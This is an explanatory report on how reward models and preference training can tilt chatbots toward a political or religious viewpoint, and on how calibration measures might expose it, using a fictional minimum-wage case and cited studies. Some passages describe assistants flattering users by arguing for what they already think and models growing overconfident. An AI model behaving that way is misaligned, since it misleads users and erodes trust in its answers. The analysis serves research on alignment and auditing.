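# Calibration of reward models tuned to a political or religious viewpoint

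## How preference training gives a model a viewpoint

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers build it from judgements by people or another AI system about which of two answers is better. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method became widely known with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and it produces much of the tone and format people now expect from a chatbot. It can also give a chatbot a political or religious viewpoint. If the judgements favour one side of a dispute, the scores will tend to favour that side, and so will the chatbot.

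Suppose a user asks whether a state should raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour, and a language model writes two answers. One opens with the pay of low earners and treats the risk to jobs as small, while the other opens with small employers and treats the gains in pay as uneven. A hundred Democrats and a hundred Republicans each pick the answer they think is better. Seventy-eight of the Democrats pick the answer that opens with pay, compared with 30 of the Republicans. If a developer trains one reward model on the Democrats' choices and another on the Republicans', the two models will rank the answers in opposite orders, even if neither answer contains a false sentence.

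### From comparisons to a trained model

The two hundred choices are preference data, meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a rater preferred. Real datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Some projects also ask raters how strongly they prefer the winner, but developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert (2026) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the other answer, and a model can still learn from a pair in which both are wrong.

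To fit a reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and add a small output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The reward model scores both answers in each pair in the data. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater would pick one over the other. Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the rater's actual choice more probable. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can serve its purpose of scoring answers that no rater has seen.

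In the next stage, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These steps repeat with new prompts. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what raters like, and training hard against it produces answers that score well but read badly. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the minimum-wage case, training against the Democrats' reward model would produce a chatbot that tends to open with pay, while the Republicans' would produce one that tends to open with employers. Nobody gives either chatbot new evidence about wages or jobs at any stage.

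Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, uses the same data but skips the separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference. For each pair of answers, DPO measures how much more or less likely each has become compared with the frozen copy, and adjusts the weights so that the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Often both become less likely, and the rejected one falls further. Lambert points out that DPO still learns a reward model in a sense, since the change in an answer's probability relative to the frozen copy works as a score. A group that uses DPO leaves no separate reward model to inspect, but anyone with both the trained model and the frozen copy can calculate the implied scores.

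Viewpoint tuning here means preference-based training of either kind that rewards answers favouring a political or religious position, intentionally or not.

### Where a viewpoint can enter

The most obvious way for a viewpoint to enter a model is through the choice of raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real experiment to the minimum-wage case. The team asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The team then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven language models on liberal and conservative feedback, in equal amounts. The copies tuned on liberal feedback scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness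 than those tuned on conservative feedback, with no significant difference in toxicity.

The raters' politics affected the finished models, but the effect was small and limited to the quality the raters had judged. Even this result calls for some caution, because the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another language model that has had preference training of its own. Agreement was modest among the liberal raters and slightly lower among the conservatives, so a "conservative reward model" would be a compromise between people who often disagree.

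A group can also get preference data from opinion surveys, without asking anyone to compare answers. In the method that *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes, a language model rewrites each survey question as a chat exchange. For a given demographic group, a reply expressing the group's most common answer is labeled "chosen" and a reply expressing any other answer is labeled "rejected". The method drops questions on which all the groups being compared share the same top answer, because these don't show how the groups differ. A group split 55 to 45 on a question can produce the same training pairs as a group split 95 to 5, so the tuned model learns the majority's position but not how narrow the majority was.

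Pooling raters from both parties is only a partial remedy, because the resulting reward model can still strongly favor one side. In the made-up case, 108 of the 200 raters chose the answer that opens with pay, so a reward model fitted to all of them should give that answer a 54% chance of winning. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models produced similar score gaps on pairs that divided annotators and pairs where they agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

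Rating instructions can slant preference data just as a hand-picked panel can. Companies that buy the data agree with their suppliers on long documents that set out priorities and corner cases. These instructions will push the data in opposite directions depending on whether they tell raters to mark down any answer that neglects low-paid workers or any answer that neglects small firms. A church or a secularist society could likewise write a guide that favours its own views, and the raters would not need to share them. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values.

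The exact question raters are asked probably matters a good deal. In the experiment behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and rated how slanted they were. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. But preference data normally record which answer a rater thinks is better, and people who agree on which answer leans left can still disagree about that.

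Increasingly, the rater is another language model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles, and a language model reads a pair of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Training then uses these choices as it would a person's. Any viewpoint comes from the written principles and the judge's own habits. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attempt to remove slant using an AI judge, which places each answer on a bias scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. An answer scored 3 earns a reward of 4, an answer scored 2 or 4 earns 2, and an answer scored 1 or 5 earns 1. Moving the top reward to one end of the scale would make the same method train a model toward a viewpoint. Even with the top reward in the middle, the result depends on what the judge counts as balanced.

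A reward model can also inherit a viewpoint from the pretrained model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They had the models score every word fragment in the vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". The same developer had used the same preference data to build one on Llama, which gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. In the run they tracked most closely, on about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built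 on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others with that much data.

Preferring the word "Freedom" is different from favouring a party, and some evidence suggests that party lean arises later in training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put questions from a large American election survey to three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The pretrained models sat near the political centre, with one partial exception, and the tuned versions sat close to the average strong Democrat. The paper attributes the shift mainly to tuning. This is compatible with the finding about "Freedom", since a model's general values could survive from pretraining while its positions on policy come from the raters. However, tuning also made the models' answers more consistent with one another, so part of the pretrained models' apparent moderation may come from scattered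 answers that average out.

Finally, a model can pick up a viewpoint from its users. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or occasionally ask users to choose the better of two answers, and companies may train on these responses. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, warned in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) against tuning models on naive customer feedback. In one of the essay's scenarios, assistants get the most approval on contentious topics by making a good case for what the user already thinks and a weak one for the other side. If most users share a viewpoint, such feedback produces a lean that nobody at the company chose. If users' views are mixed, the model may learn to agree with each user, and an average over all users would then show no lean.

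Outsiders can seldom inspect any of this directly. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Someone who suspects viewpoint tuning will usually have to rely on what the finished model can supply, such as probabilities.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability should turn out to be true. Suppose a fictional state raises its minimum wage, and a language model gives probabilities for ten claims about the following year. A year later, official figures show whether each claim was true.

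| Claim about the year after the rise | Model's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay in restaurants rose | 80% | True |
| The number of jobs in the state grew | 80% | True |
| Staff turnover in fast food fell | 80% | True |
| The poverty rate fell | 80% | False |
| Spending on food assistance fell | 80% | False |
| Teenage employment fell | 40% | True |
| Restaurant prices rose faster than other prices | 40% | True |
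| More restaurants closed than opened | 40% | False |
| Average weekly hours in retail fell | 40% | False |
| Youth unemployment rose above the national rate | 40% | False |

Of the five claims at 40%, two came true, which is 40%. Of the five at 80%, three came true, which is 60%. On this tiny sample, the model is well calibrated at 40% and overconfident at 80%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The claim about restaurant pay got 0.8 and came true, so it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The claim about poverty got 0.8 and proved false, so it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The claim about teenage employment got 0.4 and came true, so it scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The model's Brier score over all ten claims is 0.26.

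When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks a claim has an 80% chance of being true has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and a worse one of 0.20 if they report 100%. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Expected calibration error measures only the mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. To calculate it, we group the claims by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that came true, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 20 points and zero, in groups of equal size, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

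The two measures can give different results. Half of the ten claims were true, so a model that answered 50% every time would have an expected calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.25, slightly better than that of the model in the table, but its answers would not help users decide which claims to believe.

### Will the probabilities give the tuning away?

Supporters of the rise would like the five claims at 80% to be true, and opponents might cite the five at 40%. The model is overconfident only about the supporters' claims. This is roughly the pattern one might expect if the Democrats' reward model had trained the chatbot to sound sure of good news about minimum wages. A chatbot trained on the Republicans' choices might show the opposite pattern. Ten claims are too few to tell, because even if a model were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five independent claims at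 80% would come true about a quarter of the time. With several hundred claims, the same pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

The central question is therefore whether a model tuned to a group's view will show that view in the probabilities it gives to disputed claims. It plausibly could, because raters who like hearing that their side is right may reward confident statements that it is, and the confidence may spread to false claims. It is equally plausible that the probabilities won't show the view. The two answers about the minimum wage differed in what they put first and what they stressed, and a model could learn those habits without changing its probability that teenage employment will fall.

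The wish for such a check goes back at least to Barnes, who worried about persuasion. Barnes argued that training a model to persuade is much easier than training it to explain correctly, because a developer can ask raters whether they feel persuaded, but checking an explanation takes an expert. By Barnes's estimate, $100 million would pay people to have about 30 million ten-minute conversations with a model. Highly persuasive AI could help political and religious movements keep their members and pass on their doctrines unchanged. People would then have reason to shield themselves and their children from every rival's AI, and society might split into isolated groups or come under a stable authoritarian government. Barnes thought this threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard worry about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but still worth working on if the remedies took few resources.

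One proposed remedy was a norm that developers train models for truthfulness, neutrality and calibration "rather than to specific sets of values". At the time, Barnes saw perhaps more interest and progress in fitting language models to chosen values than in making them accurate. The norm is attractive to people who distrust each other's politics, because a Democrat and a Republican who can't agree on what a chatbot should value might still agree that claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true 80% of the time.

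The proposal concerned what developers should aim for. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers no evidence that calibration would also catch a developer who aimed at something else. Barnes wrote that even a careful attempt at truthfulness would be hard to carry out without locking in existing biases and assumptions, a difficulty that applies whether calibration is a goal or a check. The essay's example is social media fact-checking, which had led to the removal of posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Barnes therefore wanted someone to write a better guide for the people who label claims as true or false. In the fictional state, official figures determined which claims counted as true, and nobody disputed those figures.

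## Agreement with raters and agreement with evidence

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into predictions of which answers raters will prefer, and a developer can check these against raters' actual choices. The model has good rater calibration if about 80% of raters pick the first of two answers when it predicts 80%, and its predictions are as accurate at other levels. The ten claims about the minimum wage tested evidence calibration, where the standard is whether the claims are true. Standard training pushes a reward model towards rater calibration, but whether it also improves evidence calibration depends on whether the raters prefer true answers.

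### What the scores mean

Call the two answers A and B, their scores r(A) and r(B), and the difference between the scores d. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% probability of being the rater's choice. If response A scores two points higher, its probability is 88%. The loss for a rated pair is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, so the loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%.

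Now suppose that a very large number of raters compare the same pair, and a share p of them choose A. The average loss is

L = −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P).

As d grows, L changes at the rate P − p. While the model's probability is below the raters' share, widening the gap between the scores reduces the loss. Once it is above, narrowing the gap does. The loss is lowest where P = p, and that happens when

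d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the raters' preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the loss in this form for the case of unlimited data. This loss is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so a reward model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the raters' true split. The model is always forecasting a rater's choice, and the derivation does not depend on whether the answers are true.

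The result needs a lot of data. If a pair has a single rating, the observed share is 100% or 0%, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the score gap widens. The reward model can then reach 80% only by treating similar pairs alike. Some researchers also assume unanimity. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) follows what it calls standard practice and gives the true preference for the winning answer a probability of 1, so a recorded choice of the other answer counts as noise. Practices like these may help explain why *Diverging Preferences* found score gaps about as wide on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

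The result also holds only if the model is flexible and the raters' choices fit a single scale. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up, and the model has to predict that 94% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores can match all three percentages.

### From an 80% preference to a 73% habit

According to official figures, the poverty rate did not fall in the year after the fictional state raised its minimum wage. Suppose a developer asks Democrats to compare two answers to the question "Did poverty fall?" and 80% prefer the one that says it did. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which corresponds to a prediction that 80% of these raters will prefer it. The model's rater calibration on this pair is therefore perfect, even though the preferred answer is false.

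The difference is again 1.39 if 80% of Republicans prefer an answer saying that more restaurants closed than opened, which the figures also showed to be false. It is the same if 80% of them prefer the answer that teenage employment fell, which was true.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The usual objective is the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the untuned checkpoint, the version saved before the viewpoint tuning. A large β keeps the chatbot close to that checkpoint. The exact solution, which *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds on, gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). With two answers, the odds of the first against the second change by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the first answer's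 score minus the second's.

If the untuned checkpoint asserts in 40% of its answers that poverty fell, its odds of making the claim are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by exp(1.39) = 4, which gives 2.67, or a probability of 2.67/3.67, about 73%. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2.77) = 16, the odds become 10.7, and the chatbot asserts the claim about 91% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of answers asserting the claim |
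|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57% |
| 1 | 4 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 99% |

The raters' 80% does not appear in the last column. The chatbot would match it only if the developer happened to set β to about 0.77. So even the reward model's calibration to its raters does not carry over to what the chatbot writes. Every row would stay the same if the official figures had shown a fall in poverty.

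These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real run may not reach. DPO has the same optimum. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β times the change in log-odds in place of the score difference, so a DPO model that fits the 80% split also multiplies the odds by exp(1.39/β).

The 73% is how often the chatbot says that poverty fell. If asked a hundred times, it will say yes in about 73 answers. A user who asks once will probably see a flat yes and has no way of knowing about the other 27. This frequency can differ from the chatbot's stated probability, which is the number it writes when someone asks how likely it is that poverty fell. The raters never compared answers to that question, so the tuned chatbot might still reply 40%, or it might reply 73% or 95%. The formula can't be used to predict which, because the reply depends on how the new habit spreads from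 one kind of prompt to another. The audit this report examines uses stated probabilities. Researchers often use a third quantity, the probability that the model gives to the words of its own answer, which can differ from both of the others.

Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" in another sense. They call a reward calibrated when it equals the chance that an answer outscores a random answer from the untuned model to the same prompt, with ties counting half. By that measure, the answer asserting that poverty fell gets 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. It would get the same 0.8 if only 51% of the raters had preferred it, because the measure uses only the order of the scores. A developer who advertises a "calibrated reward" in this sense is therefore not claiming that the reward matches agreement among raters or the strength of the evidence.

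### When both parties rate

Suppose the developer adds an equal number of Republicans, and 20% of them prefer the answer that poverty fell. The panel is now split 50–50, so the score difference is zero and the chatbot still asserts the claim 40% of the time. This apparent neutrality depends on the make-up of the panel. With 150 Democrats and 50 Republicans, 65% of the raters prefer the answer, and at β = 1 the chatbot asserts the claim 55% of the time.

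The zero also hides the disagreement among raters, because a reward model gives the same zero to two answers that all the raters found equally good. *PEBS* (2026) says that pooling produces a model of the average rater, who corresponds to no individual annotator. In the example, the average rater has no preference between the answers about poverty, although almost everyone on the panel does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the ratings but isn't given to the reward model, such as a rater's party or income. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority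 slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the grant.

When raters compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, the fitted scores provably rank the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The ranking depends on how often people prefer an answer and much less on how strongly they prefer it. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, however many there are.

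Under Borda count, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans might rate three answers about raising the minimum wage, one in favour, one against and one balanced. Everyone ranks their own side's answer first and the balanced one second. The answer in favour wins 55% of its comparisons on average, the balanced one 50% and the answer against 45%. If the Republicans instead pretend to like the balanced answer best, it wins 45% of its comparisons with the answer in favour and all of those with the answer against. Its average rises to 72.5%, so it ranks first. The result may be a better chatbot, but the preference data no longer record what the Republicans think, and calibrating to raters can only mean calibrating to the preferences they report.

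Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. In one version this is a bell curve with its own mean and width, and in another it is a list of probabilities over evenly spaced scores. The predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds a random draw from B's. Training raises this chance for the answers that raters chose.

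An even split on one pair cannot show whether the raters were indifferent or strongly divided, but comparisons with other answers can. An answer that half the panel loves and half hates will also split the panel when compared with a mediocre third answer, while an answer that everyone finds fairly good will nearly always beat the mediocre one. The method fits a wide spread to the divisive answer and a narrow spread to the one everyone finds fairly good.

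The main test used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons came from raters told to choose the more helpful answer and half from raters told to choose the less harmful one. The reward model was not told which instruction applied to which pair. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores explained by the answers themselves rather than by hidden context. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that the method detected the conflict between the two instructions.

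Replacing the two instructions with two parties should produce a similar drop, although the experiment did not include this. A developer could then use the spread to identify pairs that people disagree about. *PEBS* instead fits separate adjustments for each rater, which requires a record of who rated what.

A developer can also use the spread to favour cautious answers, by scoring each answer at the bottom of its range. In a test with prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, one model scored the harmful reply higher in 32% of cases without this rule and 13% with it. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts stayed at 66%. In politics, the same rule would mark down anything that either party hates. But if Democrats hate to read that poverty did not fall, and Republicans equally hate to read that it did, the rule would penalise the true answer and the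 false one alike, because it still relies on raters' opinions.

### Calibrated against what?

Two papers from 2026 measured how well calibrated current reward models are on questions with marked answers. Neither used the split among raters as its standard.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Each item has a prompt and four answers, one of which is marked as correct. The researchers converted each model's four scores into probabilities that add up to one, then calculated the error. Models with low calibration error also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in mathematics and following precise instructions, perhaps because one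 small mistake in those categories can ruin an otherwise good answer.

This experiment judges answers by the benchmark's answer key, in which "correct" often means something other than true. An answer can be marked incorrect because it wanders off topic. The measure also has the weakness illustrated by the ten claims about the minimum wage. A reward model that gave every answer a 25% chance of being correct would have a calibration error of zero, since exactly one in four is correct.

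A model that is perfectly calibrated to its raters could still be poorly calibrated against an answer key. Suppose raters split 80–20 on a large set of pairs, so the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 80%. If the majority is right in 95% of the pairs, the model is underconfident. If the majority is right only half the time, which is plausible when partisan raters judge claims that favor their side, the model is far too confident.

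*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one answer beats another is calculated from their two sets of probabilities, much as in distributional preference learning. A further stage of training uses answers labelled "good", "normal" or "bad", and shifts probability towards ratings of 7 to 9 for good answers and 1 to 3 for bad ones. On the first RewardBench, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters had a calibration error of 26.7%. Training it on preferences reduced the error to 10.6%, and adding the quality labels reduced it to 5.2%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then to 91%.

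The improvement is large, but it is again measured against a set of verdicts. The researchers grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The calibration error of 5.2% therefore describes agreement with those judges about quality. They may judge usefulness well, but on a contested question GPT-4o's verdict could have the same lean that an auditor is trying to detect. The researchers suspect that biases in their own training labels, which AI produced and people corrected in a simple manual pass, lowered some of their benchmark results.

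Thies and colleagues also describe a project by Halpern and colleagues (2025) that takes raters as the standard. The project trains a group of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of opinion among annotators. This is the right target for people who want a chatbot to reflect the range of public opinion, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know whether poverty fell.

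### Why preference training makes models overconfident

Preference training can damage calibration even when it has nothing to do with politics. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence in its exam answers closely matched its accuracy, but that the match grew worse after further training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found one cause in the reward models. They took answers from RewardBench and attached a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models tended to rate the one with high confidence above the one with low confidence, even when the benchmark marked that answer as the worse of its pair.

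Training a chatbot against such scores rewards it for sounding sure. In the same paper, models rated their confidence on a multiple-choice test. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training but bunched near the top of the scale afterwards, whether the models were trained with reinforcement learning or DPO.

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. The first retrains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. The second adjusts the reward during training, so that confidence adds to the reward if an answer scores above the running average and subtracts from it if the answer scores below. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first fix cut the calibration error of a small Llama model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither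 fix needs an answer key, but both would go wrong with partisan raters, because they work only when raters mostly prefer correct answers, as raters of mathematics and general-knowledge answers do.

On the question about poverty, the second repair would reward confidence in the false answer. Suppose the running average is zero, the false answer that poverty fell scores 0.69, and the true answer that it didn't scores -0.69, which keeps the gap at 1.39. With the paper's settings, the false answer earns 1.39 if the chatbot states full confidence and nothing if it states none, while the true answer loses 1.39 at full confidence. Because the repair ties confidence to the raters' approval, Democratic or Republican raters would teach the chatbot to be sure of their own party's claims.

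The optimisation is a second cause. In the table above, weakening the penalty turned an 80% preference into a choice made 91% or 99% of the time, without anyone asking for more certainty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied this kind of sharpening on 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. They compared five pretrained models with their tuned versions and counted the wrong answers given a probability of at least 95%. The pretrained models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many. In the worst case, the expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

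The tuned models were also less accurate, by about 8 to 11 percentage points, but that drop is too small to explain a tenfold rise in confident errors. The chat format does not explain the rise either, because the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones when the researchers gave both the same bare prompts. Repeated sampling was little help, since it kept producing the same wrong name in about two-thirds of these cases.

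Huang and colleagues trace the problem through successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example answers first narrows the range of words the model considers. Preference training then widens the gap between the favoured word and the alternatives. The standard objective sets no limit on this gap, because when every pair has one recorded winner, a bigger gap always lowers the loss. The team added a cap to DPO, which cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Even with a third fewer of these errors, a model would still make many times more than its pretrained version.

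This study uses the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer. The probabilities a model states may be better calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their word probabilities, but it also cites findings that stated confidence tends to be too high.

The problem remains when an answer key replaces the raters. Developers of reasoning models often give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets 0, just like a confident mistake. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other tests, its average calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

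Overconfidence in a chatbot is weak evidence of viewpoint tuning, because chatbots with no particular politics are overconfident too. An audit therefore needs tests that separate overconfidence from partisan error.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Damani and colleagues propose rewarding agreement with evidence directly. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q, which comes to 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong.

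Suppose the evidence available to the model gives a 30% chance that poverty fell. If the model answers yes and states 95%, its expected reward is −0.33. If it answers yes and states 30%, the expected reward is 0.09. If it answers no and states 70%, the expected reward is 0.49, the highest possible. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right has the highest expected reward, p², when the stated probability q equals p. Since p² grows with p, the model should also choose the most likely answer to maximize its reward. Under the Democrats' reward model, by contrast, yes scored 1.39 higher than no, whatever the evidence.

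Both parts of the reward, correctness and the Brier score, are necessary. If a developer uses the Brier score alone, a model can give an absurd answer, state a 0% probability that it is correct, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn to do this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a related failure in a method that rewards a match between an answer's correctness and its agreement with the model's other attempts. If every attempt gives a different answer and only one is right, the right one gets the lowest reward, because no other attempt agrees with it. That paper also adds a reward for correctness.

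The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would get a higher reward of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to proper scoring rules with bounded penalties.

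The test used a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and some of the paragraphs it needed to answer the questions were removed to create real uncertainty. Training with the simple right-or-wrong reward gave a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the new reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 63% and 62%. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error to 0.34.

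The results on unfamiliar material are less encouraging for auditing political claims. On the six other tests, the model's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the conventionally trained model. Its stated confidence still typically differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Training on trivia and mathematics might improve a chatbot's probabilities for claims about wages or religious history, but these experiments do not test that.

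Given an answer key for contested questions, a developer could train on them directly, but the method would calibrate the model to whatever verdicts the key contained. Bradley–Terry training already applies a proper scoring rule to raters' choices, and Damani and colleagues apply one to the answers in a benchmark. If a party or a church supplied the verdicts, a proper scoring rule would reward the model for predicting those verdicts, whether or not they were true.

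## Which contested questions can be checked against evidence

To score a model's probabilities, an auditor needs an answer key that marks each claim true or false. For some contested questions, both sides accept the same answer key. For example, a Democrat and a Republican can both look up the poverty rate that the fictional state's statistics office publishes. But no office rules on whether the state owes its workers a living wage, so the auditor has to sort the questions before asking them. Most political and religious disputes involve claims of five kinds.

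| Kind of claim | Political example | Religious example | Answer key | Is calibration defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The poverty rate fell last year | Fewer than half of adults called themselves Christian in the last census | Official figures and archives | Yes |
| Forecast | The governing party will lose seats at the next election | The next pope will be African | The outcome | Yes, once the outcome is known |
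| Causal claim with incomplete evidence | The minimum-wage rise reduced teenage employment | Going to services regularly makes people live longer | Expert judgement or pooled studies | In principle, but the verdicts are provisional |
| Content of a platform or doctrine | The party's platform promises a $15 minimum wage | The Catholic Church allows cremation | The texts and their recognised interpreters | Yes, as a test of knowledge about the platform or doctrine |
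| Value or metaphysics | The state owes every worker a living wage | God exists | None that both sides accept | No |

Even recorded facts depend on definitions. In 2021 the official US poverty rate barely moved, while the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which also counts tax credits and non-cash benefits, fell by more than a percentage point. "Poverty fell in 2021" is true only by the supplemental measure, so anyone asking about it has to specify the measure.

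Forecasts have the most reliable answer key, because events determine the answers and the model can't have read about them in training. But a long list of forecasts may contain less information than it seems to. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, made a related point about training in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours: large-scale events are so interconnected that they provide few independent data points, however many questions a developer writes about them. A single polling error could make a model miss a hundred forecasts about one election.

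Causal claims are harder to check. In the fictional state teenage employment did fall, but whether the higher minimum wage caused the fall depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Similarly, people who go to religious services may have been healthier to begin with. Causal claims are still true or false, so a model's calibration on them is well defined, but the auditor has to rely on experts to judge which are true. If 70% of economists blame the wage rise and the auditor marks the claim true, the audit measures agreement with most economists, which is close to rater calibration with better-informed raters.

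An atheist can check a claim about Catholic teaching as easily as a bishop can. A model that assigns 95% probability to "the Church teaches that the bread becomes the body of Christ" has not assigned any probability to the bread actually becoming the body of Christ. Similarly, a model can describe a party's platform accurately without endorsing it.

Calibration cannot be checked for claims about values and metaphysics, because there is no set of settled cases from which to work out how often such claims turn out true. An auditor can check only whether a chatbot's probabilities are coherent, for example whether a chatbot that gives 70% to "God exists" gives 30% to "God does not exist". Most people who argue about God's existence think that the claim is either true or false, whereas philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false in the same sense, but this makes little difference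 to the audit.

### Taking a mixed question apart

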